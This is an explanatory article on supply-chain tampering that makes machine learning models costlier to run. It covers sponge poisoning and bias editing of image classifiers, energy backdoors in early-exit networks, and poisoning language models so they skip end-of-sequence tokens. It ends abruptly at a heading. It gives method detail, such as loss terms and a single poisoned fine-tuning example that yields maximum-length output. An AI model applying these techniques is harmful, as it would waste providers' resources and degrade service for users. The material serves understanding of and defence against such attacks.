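# Hidden running costs from tampered third-party machine learning models

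## How a supplied model can raise the cost of running it

A machine learning model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that a program combines with an input to compute an output, such as a label for a photograph or a paragraph of text. Training sets the weights. Each later use of the model, called inference, also uses computing time and electricity, which a busy service must pay for as long as it runs the model. Many organisations now run models they did not train. Researchers have shown that whoever prepared such a model can alter it so that its answers stay about as accurate but each takes more computation, energy or money to produce.

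The deploying provider is the organisation that runs the model for its users and pays for the computation. The upstream supplier is whoever trained, fine-tuned, converted or published the model before the provider received it. A tampered model is one whose weights somebody changed on purpose before delivery, either directly or through the training data. To measure the harm, the provider needs a reference model, which is a trusted version of the same model. The cost multiplier is the cost of a request on the tampered model divided by its cost on the reference model. Without a reference model, the provider may not be able to tell from the bill whether a model was tampered with or is just inefficient.

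### How a provider comes to run someone else's model

The simplest route is a download from a public hub. *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing model ancestry, reports that Hugging Face, the best-known hub, hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Its field for naming a model's parent is optional, and nobody verifies it. Horwitz and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found no documented parentage for more than 60% of the models. Many models are adapted or repackaged copies. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have 151,448 derivatives, according to Hugging Face's 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research. Whoever uploads a copy controls every weight in it, and the provider often has only the uploader's word for where it came from.

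Large companies do this too. Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that Airbnb built a customer service agent on Qwen. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 and disclosed only later that it was built on Kimi, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The congressional committees that investigated both firms were worried about national security, not running costs, but the cases show that the arrangement is ordinary and that a product's customers may not know whose weights they are using.

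A second route is outsourced fine-tuning, in which a contractor trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The contractor has full access to the weights and is supposed to change them, so a change in the weights does not prove tampering. *FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker in this position, who needs no contact with the provider's systems after delivery. Someone who supplies only training data has less control. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker contributes a small fraction of the fine-tuning examples, perhaps through a public dataset, and never touches the weights or the training procedure. Corrupting training data or updates so that a model learns unwanted behaviour is called poisoning, and it can lead an honest contractor to deliver a tampered model without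 knowing it.

Suppliers also deliver adapters, which are small files of extra weights that modify a larger base model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that the common method, LoRA, freezes the base and trains the adapter separately, and that the serving software must load the adapter on the exact base version it was trained against. An adapter's author cannot alter the base file but controls a correction that applies every time the model runs. Keeping the files separate helps the provider defend against tampering somewhat, because the provider can fetch the base from its original publisher and run it with and without the adapter. Merging the two files prevents this comparison unless the supplier publishes both forms, as *Pramana* (2026), a small fine-tuning project, did.

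Finally, tampering can hide in converted copies of a model. A converter may quantise a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to save memory, and this rewrites nearly the whole file. Comparing the result with somebody else's conversion may not reveal tampering, because conversions of the same model can differ anyway. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) reports an experiment in which six quantised versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model, from five independent codebases, all differed from one another. A checksum can confirm that a file arrived as its publisher posted it, but not that the publisher converted the model faithfully.

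### What a request costs

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Serving a request has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and the full model runs once for each new token (*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, 2026). Decoding continues until the model produces an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the answer, or reaches the output cap, the provider's limit on tokens per request. The weights determine how likely the end-of-sequence token is at each step, so whoever sets them has a good deal of influence over how long the provider's machines run.

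The cost of each decoding step comes mainly from memory traffic. To produce even one token, the accelerator (usually a GPU, a chip built for parallel arithmetic) has to fetch the model's weights from its memory. A server spreads that cost by decoding many requests in a batch, so that one fetch serves them all. But each request needs its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that grows with every token and that the accelerator rereads at every step. With long texts, this cache can rival or exceed the weights in size, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). A longer answer therefore occupies memory for longer, and its later tokens cost slightly more than its early ones.

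McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, turn this into a cost formula. If a batch of B requests takes time L on hardware that costs c per unit of time, each request costs c × L / B. They model the time, using measured GPU latencies, as

L = prefill time + y × (d + eB + fBx)

where x is the number of input tokens, y the number of output tokens, and d, e and f are constants of the hardware. Everything in the second term scales with y. Doubling the output doubles the decoding time. A longer prompt makes each output token dearer. A larger batch makes each token slower to arrive but cheaper to produce, because more requests share the machine's time.

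The gap between reading and writing tokens is especially wide in energy use. Ruf and Detyniecki (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, measured GPU power while two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters processed prompts of different lengths. To find the energy per output token, they measured runs that generated 128 tokens, subtracted the energy used to process the prompt alone, and divided the rest by 128. With vLLM, a widely used serving program, one output token took about 850 times the energy of one input token at short contexts and about 750 times at 112,000 tokens. With unoptimised software, the ratio was between about 150 and 230 because reading the prompt also wasted energy. They tested single requests without batching, so the gap should be smaller on a busy server, where several requests share each fetch of the model's weights.

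Prices differ in the same direction, but by much less. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 and $50, so output costs five times as much as input for both models. Li and colleagues attribute the higher output price to the time and energy of running the full model for each output token, plus a share of the hardware cost.

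An image classifier typically makes a single pass per picture instead of generating tokens, so its running cost depends on how much work that pass involves. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) relates the energy of a pass chiefly to the number of arithmetic operations and the number of memory accesses. Many networks set an internal value to zero whenever the sum feeding into it is negative, and some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. The share of these internal values that are zero is called activation sparsity. A model with lower activation sparsity can give the same label but cost more to run on such a chip.

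So a dishonest supplier has two broad ways to make a request dearer: more passes through the model, or more work in each pass.

### From costly inputs to altered models

Researchers first explored raising a model's running costs through its inputs. Shumailov and colleagues posted their paper in June 2020 and presented it at a 2021 IEEE security conference. They looked for "sponge examples", inputs of ordinary size that use as much energy or time as possible. With text, this works partly because inputs with the same number of characters can have different numbers of tokens. In one of their illustrations, the word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, but seven with a single typo. Across the language models they tested, sponge examples often raised energy use and latency by a factor of 30. They also increased the response time of Microsoft Azure's translation service by a factor of 6,000.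 Image models were less vulnerable.

Researchers later found other inputs that make models use more energy or time. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than a dozen, including text that makes translation systems produce needlessly long output and images that keep an object detector from discarding its surplus candidate detections. The survey separates attacks that manipulate a model's inputs when it runs from attacks that alter its weights beforehand. An early example of the second kind is sponge poisoning, which Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) used in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* to make image classifiers consume more energy on every input.

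Costly prompts and altered models need different defences. An attacker who relies on costly prompts has to keep sending them, and the provider can limit that person's requests, close the account or filter out odd-looking text. A supplier who has altered the model needs to do nothing more after delivery. Ordinary customers then trigger the extra cost with ordinary questions, so there may be no suspicious account to block or odd text to filter out. The effect lasts until the provider replaces or repairs the model. However, altering a model requires a place in its supply chain, while anyone with access to a public service can try a costly prompt.

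A tampered model can raise running costs without extra traffic. A provider's total cost is the number of requests times the average cost of each. A tampered model raises the average cost, whereas a conventional denial-of-service attack raises the number of requests, which most operators watch closely. Accuracy tests before deployment will not reveal the higher cost if the model's answers are still right.

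### Always-on and triggered cost

Some tampered models cost more to run on every or nearly every ordinary request, which is called always-on cost. Others contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a visual pattern. On all other inputs, a backdoored model should behave like a clean one. This makes the tampering harder to catch in testing, but it also limits the damage, because only requests with the trigger should cost more.

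Suppose that a request costs one unit on the reference model, that a share q of requests is affected, and that each affected request costs a units. The affected requests contribute q × a to the average and the rest contribute (1 − q) × 1. The average cost multiplier is the sum:

qa + (1 − q) = 1 + q(a − 1)

A hypothetical provider pays $100,000 a month, all of it proportional to the work done. A tampered model that costs 2.5 times as much on every request (q = 1, a = 2.5) would raise the bill to $250,000. A backdoor that makes a request ten times as expensive but fires on only 1% of requests (q = 0.01, a = 10) would raise the bill to $109,000. To add as much to the bill as the always-on model, the backdoor would have to fire on one request in six. At 1%, each triggered request would have to cost 151 times the normal amount, which an output cap may well prevent.

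Measurements by Wang and colleagues fit the formula well. They took an earlier backdoor that makes a language model repeat itself and mixed triggered requests with ordinary ones. When every request carried the trigger, the model generated 6.29 times as many tokens as the original. When 20% of requests carried it, the multiple was 2.10, and at 10% it was 1.50. The formula gives 2.06 and 1.53. Small gaps are expected when requests differ in length, because q should strictly be the affected requests' share of the normal cost, not their share of the number of requests. The effect of prompts that raise running costs is diluted in the same way. For the most effective one in the comparison, the multiple fell from 2.84 to 1.17 when the prompt made up a tenth of the traffic.

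Both the attacker and honest users can affect q. One of the triggers Li and colleagues chose is an everyday instruction to be brief, which honest users will type without knowing what it does. If a trigger phrase is common enough, the cost it adds approaches that of an always-on attack.

### Who bears the cost

Under a flat fee, the service provider pays any extra running cost. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and their requests normally cost $8 to serve, a 2.5-fold increase in the serving cost brings it to $20 and leaves the provider no margin.

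Per-token pricing moves much of the loss to the customer. OpenAI, for instance, applies separate rates to input, cached input and output tokens and adds up the results. At the Fable 5.2 rates, a request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 2.8 cents. If a provider charged those rates for a tampered model that wrote 2.5 times as many tokens, the customer would pay 5.8 cents, or about 2.1 times as much, because the input charge would stay the same. The provider's revenue would rise, at least until customers noticed that a competitor was cheaper. Under either pricing scheme, the provider pays for extra computation that doesn't add tokens, such as that caused by lost activation sparsity.

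An organisation that hosts a model for its own use pays for everything itself, though its accounts may not make this obvious. If it rents accelerators and adds more as demand grows, the rental bill rises. If it owns them, electricity use goes up, but the main loss is capacity. At full load, machines that handled 1,000 requests a minute handle 400 when each request takes 2.5 times as much accelerator time. Even the 1% backdoor could hurt a provider that runs close to its limit. At 95% utilisation, 9% more work exceeds the machines' capacity, and requests begin to queue.

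The slowdown also reaches requests that the tampering did not directly affect. In McDougall and Sankaralingam's model, requests in the same batch compete for memory bandwidth, so a long-running answer delays the others. The simple multiplier leaves this out and may understate the harm on a crowded server. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an overload that involved no attacker. When the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 launched, heavy traffic and an underestimate of the computation its long reasoning would need together used up the available capacity and disrupted the service.

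## Image classifiers that defeat energy-saving hardware

Sponge poisoning, the always-on attack by Cinà and colleagues, makes each pass through an image classifier more expensive by leaving far fewer zeros among the network's internal values. The added cost to the deploying provider depends mostly on the hardware. On a chip that doesn't skip calculations with zeros, the tampered classifier should cost about as much to run as an untampered one.

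### How skipping zeros saves energy

A neural network processes an image in layers. A step called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, sets a layer's negative sums to zero. An ordinary processor still multiplies those zeros by the next layer's weights, although the products change nothing. A zero-skipping accelerator avoids these multiplications and some of the memory traffic they require. Albericio and colleagues, who designed an early accelerator of this kind, found that on average 44% of a network's operations involved a zero. Cinà and colleagues report that skipping them raised throughput by a factor of 1.37.

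Suppose a layer passes on 1,000 values, of which 500 are zero, and the next layer multiplies each value by 64 weights. An ordinary processor does 64,000 multiplications, while a chip that skips zeros does 32,000. If someone tampers with the network so that 900 of the values are non-zero, the zero-skipping chip has to do 57,600 multiplications, 1.8 times as many as before, while the ordinary processor still does 64,000.

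In the example, the skipping chip would do at most 64,000 multiplications, twice its normal number, even if all 1,000 values were non-zero. An attacker can remove the saving but cannot push energy use above what the same chip would need without skipping. The increase for a whole network is usually smaller than for its worst layer, because some of the work never involved zeros. If the affected multiplications used 60% of the energy of a clean pass, increasing them 1.8-fold would multiply the total energy by 0.4 + 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.48.

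The share of nonzero outputs in a single layer can realistically rise from half to nine tenths. Cinà and colleagues saw a rise of about that size in the first ReLU layer of one tampered network, but only about 10 percentage points in the last ReLU layer. The attack worked on ReLU layers and on max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch of an image. It had little effect on layers that only multiply and add, because their outputs are almost never exactly zero.

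### Rewarding non-zero values

Training normally works by reducing a loss, a number that is high when the network's labels are wrong. The training program repeatedly nudges the weights in whichever direction lowers it. Sponge poisoning adds a second term, so that the program minimises

Σ L(x, y, w) − λ Σ E(x, w)

where x is an image, y its correct label and w the network's weights. L is the ordinary loss, summed over all the training images. E is roughly the number of non-zero values in the network while it processes x, summed only over the images for which the attacker controls the update. Because of the minus sign, the program can lower the total by making more values non-zero. The constant λ sets the exchange rate between the two aims. If it is too high, accuracy suffers, and if it is too low, little energy is wasted.

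The attacker needs to control only a small part of the training. Results were similar whether Cinà and colleagues applied the extra term to 5% or 15% of the updates. This matters in federated learning, where many participants send updates to a shared model and an attacker may control only a few of them. The attacker must still control some of the training computation, because someone who only contributes pictures to a public dataset cannot add a term to the loss. Cinà and colleagues left that weaker attacker to future work.

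E is an approximation because the true count is useless for training. It jumps from 0 to 1 the moment a value leaves zero and is flat everywhere else, so small changes to the weights usually leave it unchanged and the program gets no direction to move in. Cinà and colleagues therefore replace the count for each value a with

a² / (a² + σ)

where σ is a small positive constant. A zero still contributes 0 and a large value contributes almost 1, but the curve between them is smooth. With σ = 0.01, picked here only for illustration, a value of 0.1 contributes 0.5 and a value of 0.5 contributes 0.96. A smaller σ follows the true count more closely, but if it is too small the curve becomes nearly as abrupt as the count itself and training runs into the original problem.

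Shumailov and colleagues had used a simpler measure for their sponge examples, based on the sum of the squares of a layer's output values. It fails in training because it rewards large values rather than many non-zero ones. A layer that outputs 3, 0, 0, 0 scores 9. Doubling the 3 raises the score to 36 without removing a zero, while the output 1, 1, 1, 1, which has no zeros to skip, scores only 4. Large values also conflict with weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps weights small to prevent overfitting. When Cinà and colleagues trained networks with the older measure, energy use never rose by as much as 1% and often fell. One network's accuracy on face images dropped from 77% to 19%.

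The approximate count conflicts much less with accuracy. A value counts almost fully once it is clearly above zero, so the network can replace its zeros with small numbers that have little effect on the next layer's sums. Cinà and colleagues conjecture that training with this term can help a network find a better solution, because the network uses more of its capacity while weight decay keeps the individual values small.

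### Results on a simulated chip

Cinà and colleagues first posted the work in March 2022, and *Information Sciences* published it in 2025. The pre-publication manuscript reports tests on three image datasets: CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small photographs in ten classes; GTSRB, which has German traffic signs in 43 classes; and CelebA, which has more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities that the researchers sorted into eight classes by facial attributes. They trained two networks on each dataset, ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights and VGG-16 with about 138 million.

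The accuracies are ordinary test results, but every energy figure is simulated. Shumailov and colleagues had written a program that counts the arithmetic operations and memory accesses in a pass and estimates how much energy the pass would use on a zero-skipping chip. Cinà and colleagues used it to compute an energy ratio, the energy of a pass with skipping divided by its energy without skipping. A ratio of 0.7 means that skipping saves 30%, and a ratio of 1 means that it saves nothing. The table gives the results for the stronger version of the attack, which applies the extra term to 15% of the updates.

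| Images and network | Accuracy, clean → tampered | Energy ratio, clean → tampered | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.3% → 90.9% | 0.749 → 0.922 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 88.0% → 87.9% | 0.689 → 0.894 | 1.30 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.7% → 92.9% | 0.767 → 0.967 | 1.26 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 93.3% → 93.2% | 0.708 → 0.956 | 1.35 |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 76.2% → 78.1% | 0.673 → 0.978 | 1.46 |
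| CelebA, VGG-16 | 77.1% → 79.7% | 0.627 → 0.984 | 1.57 |

The multipliers differ partly because the hardware saved more energy on some clean networks than on others. The highest possible multiplier is 1 divided by the clean ratio, which is 1.59 for VGG-16 on CelebA and 1.34 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. On CelebA the attack removed nearly all of the saving. A milder version, with a smaller λ, gave multipliers of 1.12 to 1.54.

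In the original experiments, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in the worst case and rose on CelebA. *The SkipSponge attack* (te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, 2025) reports a rerun that used a single setting for all models instead of tuning it to each one. The energy increases on CIFAR-10 were close to the originals, at 23% for ResNet-18 and 33% for VGG-16. But VGG-16's accuracy dropped from 88% to 74% on traffic signs and from 55% to 44% on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes. The attack can be concealed, but this takes some care, because a buyer with any test images would notice a loss of 14 points.

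Cinà and colleagues point out that if a buyer sets a maximum energy use for the hardware, an attacker can lower λ until the model passes. A tight limit is hard to set because the clean networks in the table range from 0.63 to 0.77.

### What happens on real hardware

According to te Lintelo and colleagues, none of the zero-skipping accelerators cited in two of the main papers on these attacks has been built as a physical chip. The accelerators' designers tested them in simulators and estimated their energy use with chip-design software. So most of the evidence comes from simulating both the attack and the chip.

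At least one commercial chip skips zeros. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes the neural processor in Samsung's Exynos 9820, a phone chip. Its efficiency rises from 3.6 to 11.5 trillion operations per second per watt when 75% of a network's weights are zero. That is a bigger saving than in any of the simulations, but it comes from zeros in the weights, which are fixed when the supplier delivers the model. Sponge poisoning removes zeros from the values the network computes for each picture, so it would not directly reduce the savings on a chip that skipped only zero weights. A supplier could deliver a model with fewer zero weights, but the provider can count those in the file.

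Wang and colleagues then tested tampered models on two Android phones, producing the most detailed physical measurements so far. They trained MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, two small networks designed for phones, on CIFAR-10 with the sponge poisoning objective. An app classified test images continuously for about half an hour, with the phone in flight mode, other programs closed and the screen at its dimmest. One phone had a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, Qualcomm's newest processor at the time, and the other had an older Snapdragon 845 with a more limited accelerator.

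On the newer phone, the clean MobileNetV3 used 16% of the battery, while three versions tampered with at increasing strength used 17%, 20% and 21%. For MobileNetV2, battery use rose from 16% to 20%. On the older phone, the increases were two or three percentage points, and Wang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from them. They infer that phones with more advanced accelerators may be more vulnerable.

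The battery results suggest an effect on the newer phone, but the app's current and voltage readings do not confirm it. After the first ten rounds, when the phone had warmed up, the newer phone drew 10 to 12% more power with the tampered MobileNetV3 models than with the clean one, but it also finished the same work 9 to 13% sooner. Its energy use, which is power multiplied by time, therefore changed by between −4% and +2%. With MobileNetV2, power on the newer phone went down slightly. Either measure could be off by several percent, because the battery display moves in whole percentage points and the phone slows itself down when it gets hot. The experiment also did not establish that either processor skips zero values.

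Another phone experiment suggests, by contrast, that low-end devices are at risk. According to te Lintelo and colleagues, Paul and Kourtellis (2023) found that sponge poisoning lengthened inference by 13% on average and drained the battery 15% faster on low-end devices.

A processor that does not skip zeros carries out the same multiplications whatever the values, so its cost multiplier should be close to 1. Some networks also have no saving to lose. When te Lintelo and colleagues replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, the simulated energy use of clean networks approached the worst case even without an attack. A provider is therefore exposed only if the network produces many zeros and the chip skips them.

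Measurements in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues, 2025) seem to contradict this, but they are too weak to show that the attack works on general-purpose hardware. The researchers poisoned small networks that recognise activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors, then ran them on a desktop computer with an ordinary Nvidia graphics card. Energy use and delay both rose with the share of poisoned training. The networks were so small, though, that some energy readings fell below the precision of the measuring software and came out as zero, and the researchers themselves describe the differences in energy between models as marginal.

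### Editing a finished model

Sponge poisoning requires a training run, which someone re-uploading a popular model may not want to pay for. SkipSponge, which te Lintelo and colleagues earlier called SpongeNet, instead edits a finished model's biases, the constants added just before ReLU. Raising a bias raises every sum it belongs to, so some negative sums become positive and ReLU no longer turns them into zeros. For example, if four sums are −0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, ReLU outputs two zeros, but adding 0.2 to each sum leaves only one.

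The attacker has to find biases that can be changed without reducing accuracy too much. To do this, te Lintelo and colleagues test each edit on a few sample images and keep it only if accuracy stays within a chosen tolerance and energy use does not fall. The attack needs very little data. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the edited VGG-16 used 4.0% more energy on the simulated chip, and with only five images it used 3.3% more. Most of the increase came from the first few layers, which produce the most values.

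The effect on image classifiers is small. With a tolerance of five percentage points of accuracy, SkipSponge raised the simulated energy use of eight classifiers by 1.4 to 11.8%, while sponge poisoning raised it by 6.4 to 38.6%. For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, SkipSponge lowered accuracy from 57% to 52% and raised energy use by only 1.4%. When both methods were allowed a one-point loss on CIFAR-10, SkipSponge raised ResNet-18's energy use by 2.1% and sponge poisoning raised it by 22.6%. A provider would struggle to distinguish an increase of two or three percent from normal variation in its bill, but the increase would not cost it much.

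SkipSponge did better on networks that produce images instead of labels. It raised the energy use of an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures, by 13.1%, while sponge poisoning raised it by 4.4%. It also altered the output less. The researchers showed 47 people faces from an image-editing network and from two tampered versions of it, and in 87% of their answers, people judged the SkipSponge version closer to the original.

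SkipSponge's edits are also harder to see inside the model. In the tampered VGG-16, sponge poisoning raised the share of non-zero values by 10 to 50 percentage points in every layer, in some cases to more than 99%. SkipSponge left the share unchanged in some layers and raised it by only a few points in others. A provider who runs the same images through the delivered model and a reference model should spot sponge poisoning at once by comparing the two layer by layer. Detecting SkipSponge takes a closer look at the biases, which are easy to compare if the reference model is the exact one the attacker edited.

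### Extra cost only when a trigger appears

Cinà and colleagues suggested a triggered version of their attack as a next step. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues presented one, an energy backdoor, at a signal-processing conference in 2025 and list it in their survey. It removes zeros only when a picture contains the trigger. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The attacker needs full control over the training.

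Hiding such a backdoor is harder than hiding one that changes labels, because the model has to keep both the right labels and its normal share of zeros on clean pictures. The same weights process both kinds of picture, so a change that keeps values above zero when the trigger is present is likely to keep some of them above zero when it is absent. A provider with a reference model may therefore be able to measure a small rise in energy use on clean pictures without finding the trigger.

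The financial damage is also limited. If a triggered picture costs 1.6 times the normal amount to process, about the maximum in the simulations above, and 1% of pictures contain the trigger, the bill rises by 0.6%. That seems too small an increase to motivate an attack on a data centre. An attacker seems more likely to target a particular battery-powered camera, draining it by repeatedly showing it the trigger.

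*The Dark Side of Dynamic Routing Neural Networks* (Chen et al., 2023) describes a backdoor that raises energy use without relying on zeros. It targets networks that vary how many layers they run for each input. In the type that Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe, the network has several exits along its length, each with a small classifier. If the classifier at an early exit assigns a high enough probability to one label, the network outputs that label and stops. Otherwise the picture goes on to the next block of layers. Easy pictures leave early, which saves time and energy.

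To plant the backdoor, the attacker trains the early exits to spread their probability evenly over all the labels whenever the trigger is present. No label is then likely enough for the network to stop, so a triggered picture goes through the whole network. On clean pictures, every exit learns the correct label as usual. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues classify the attack as needing only partial control over training, and list CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as the test data.

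As with the zeros, the attack can only take away a saving. If ordinary pictures leave after 40% of the work on average, a triggered picture takes at most 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times the average work. An attacker can therefore cause more waste in a network that normally saves more by stopping early. Unlike sponge poisoning, this works on any hardware, because even a graphics card uses more time and energy to run four blocks of layers than two. It is also easy to observe, because the provider can log the exit at which each picture leaves. A group of pictures that always reaches the last exit would stand out if pictures of that kind are normally easy to classify.

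### Repairing a tampered classifier

Since an added term in the loss removed the zeros, the same term with its sign reversed can bring them back. Cinà and colleagues took their tampered models and trained them further to minimise

Σ L(x, y, w) + λ Σ E(x, w)

which penalises non-zero values instead of rewarding them. On CelebA this worked better than one might expect. VGG-16's energy ratio fell from 0.984 to 0.555, below the 0.627 of the clean network, and accuracy stayed above the clean level. On CIFAR-10 both networks came back to within about three hundredths of their clean ratios, though VGG-16 lost more than two points of accuracy. The traffic signs were the exception. VGG-16 only went from 0.956 to 0.912, far above its clean ratio of 0.708, and lost about three points of accuracy as well. Pushing harder for zeros has its own danger, since parts of the network can end up outputting zero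 for every picture.

The repair took 100 passes through the training data, as many as the original training. After shorter repairs, the models were either less accurate than clean ones or used more energy. Cinà and colleagues conclude that a victim would do better to throw the model away, and in their 2025 abstract they describe the cost of repair as prohibitive for most users.

A victim who outsourced the training because they could not afford it cannot afford to retrain the model either. But a provider with heavy traffic can compare the one-time cost of retraining with the extra running cost, which continues for as long as the model is in service. If the monthly bill is C and tampering has multiplied it by m, the waste is C × (1 − 1/m) a month. For example, a hypothetical provider that pays $13,000 a month to run a model with a multiplier of 1.3 wastes $3,000 a month, so a $9,000 retraining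 would pay for itself in three months. To retrain, the provider also needs the training data and has to know that the model was tampered with. If a trusted source has a clean copy, replacing the model is cheaper than retraining it.

Quicker repairs have mostly failed against sponge poisoning. Te Lintelo and colleagues tried adding random noise to the tampered models' weights and clipping extreme weights, but neither made much difference. They then altered the biases instead, assuming the defender knows how the attacks work. Randomly reducing the biases cut the extra energy use of a SkipSponge-edited VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 from 4.0% to 0.4%. In the sponge-poisoned version of the same network, the extra energy use fell only from 32.6% to 32.3%, probably because poisoned training changes all of a network's weights and not just its biases. Setting positive biases to zero and retraining briefly had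 similar results. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, it cut SkipSponge's extra energy use from 3.0% to 0.8% and restored the lost accuracy, but did not change sponge poisoning's 22.6%. Brief retraining with a strong penalty on large weights could reverse either attack, but whenever it reduced energy use, it also reduced accuracy.

Hasan and colleagues are more hopeful about pruning, which removes the weights or whole neurons that contribute least to a network. Many developers already prune models before putting them on small devices, so using it as a defence would add almost no work. In their tests on motion-sensor networks, removing 10% of the neurons considerably reduced energy use and delay while leaving accuracy about the same. Removing more neurons reduced energy use and delay further, but accuracy began to fall.

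These results do not show that pruning undoes the tampering, because it also lowered the running costs of the clean networks, as expected when a network has fewer parts. A defender needs to know whether a pruned tampered model costs as little to run as a pruned clean one, but the differences between the models were too close to the limits of the measuring software to tell. Hasan and colleagues also found that removing individual weights reduced delay more than removing whole neurons did. This is odd because an ordinary graphics card normally still multiplies by the zeros that replace removed weights, and it is another reason to suspect measurement noise. te Lintelo and colleagues, who compared each repaired model's energy use with that of a clean one, found that pruning biases did little to repair most sponge-poisoned classifiers. Pruning may still save a provider money, but it is not a reliable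 way to remove sponge poisoning.

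## Language models trained not to stop

A tampered image classifier can waste only a limited amount of energy, because each pass contains a fixed number of multiplications. A language model has no such built-in limit, because it keeps generating text until it produces the end-of-sequence token or reaches the output cap. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed that someone who controls part of a model's training can make it omit that token. They call the attack poisoning-based denial of service (P-DoS).

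The term "denial-of-service" can be confusing. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) uses it for a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish, which spoils the answer but doesn't necessarily make it longer.

### How a model learns when to stop

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the serving program picks a token. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account, explains that the end-of-sequence token is one of the candidates. No separate rule checks whether the text answers the question.

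As a rough approximation, suppose a model has the same chance p of stopping at every step. Its average answer is then 1/p tokens long, and a share (1 − p)ⁿ of its answers runs past n tokens. With p = 1/325, the average is 325 tokens and about 0.2% of answers pass 2,048. If p is a hundred times smaller, 94% do. In real models, the chance of stopping is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and much higher after a finished answer, so an attacker has to lower it only where it is normally high.

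Fine-tuning sets these probabilities through example answers. The last token of each answer trains the model to stop, and every earlier token trains it to continue, even where the answer could have ended. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) describes this in small networks trained on sequences of nested brackets. A sequence could properly end at several points, but the training data marked only the last. A simple classifier could still identify the possible endings from the network's internal values, so a network can represent where a text could end without producing the end token there.

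The longest answers in the fine-tuning data also set a practical limit on length. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for articles of up to 30,000 words and rarely got more than about 2,000. They then fine-tuned one model on three versions of the same 180,000 examples, leaving out answers longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. The resulting models wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively. When they added 6,000 long examples to the full set, their models could write more than 10,000 words. The models were already capable of long answers, but their fine-tuning data had contained almost none.

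### One poisoned example among ten

Gao and colleagues first checked whether an attacker could get long output just by asking for it. They sent seven models 125 requests to repeat a phrase, count, continue a pattern, write a long article or recite source code, at lengths of up to 16,000 words, lines or repetitions. The models mostly refused or stopped early, and average output stayed around or below 2,000 tokens. GPT-4o wrote about 50 tokens when asked to count into the thousands. Exceptions included GPT-3.5, which usually counted until it hit its 4,096-token limit.

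They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for less than $1 through OpenAI's paid service, which lets customers supply examples but not directly change the weights or the training procedure. The service required at least ten examples, so they used nine ordinary ones and one with a repetitive answer as long as the model could produce.

On 100 requests to repeat something, the poisoned GPT-4o produced an average of 16,384 tokens, the most it could generate and 34 times the 489 tokens from a version fine-tuned on ten clean examples. GPT-4o mini reached the same maximum, 28 times its clean average of 584. The poisoning had almost no effect on ordinary requests. GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave GPT-4o's answers 9.4 out of 10 on one test set and 9.3 on another, both before and after the poisoning. The answers became slightly shorter, at 316 tokens instead of 321 on the first set.

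Describing the poisoned data as one example in ten understates its share of the training. If the nine ordinary answers averaged 300 tokens each, the tenth would contain 86% of all the answer tokens. Anyone screening a fine-tuning set should therefore check the length of the answers in tokens as well as their number. The effect of a single such example among tens of thousands is less clear, since the GPT-4o experiments used only tiny sets.

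The effect was also narrow. When asked to repeat something, the tampered models repeated it but ignored the requested number of times. Requests for articles, code or counting did not produce longer answers than before. Not every long example worked, either. When the poisoned answer was a long article, output averaged only 1,433 tokens, even on the request used in training. Very long answers that follow a simple pattern are therefore the most suspicious.

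Few honest users ask a chatbot to repeat a letter thousands of times, so a data contributor who wants to raise the provider's costs would probably have to send those requests personally. The provider could then block the contributor's account.

### A publisher who adds a trigger

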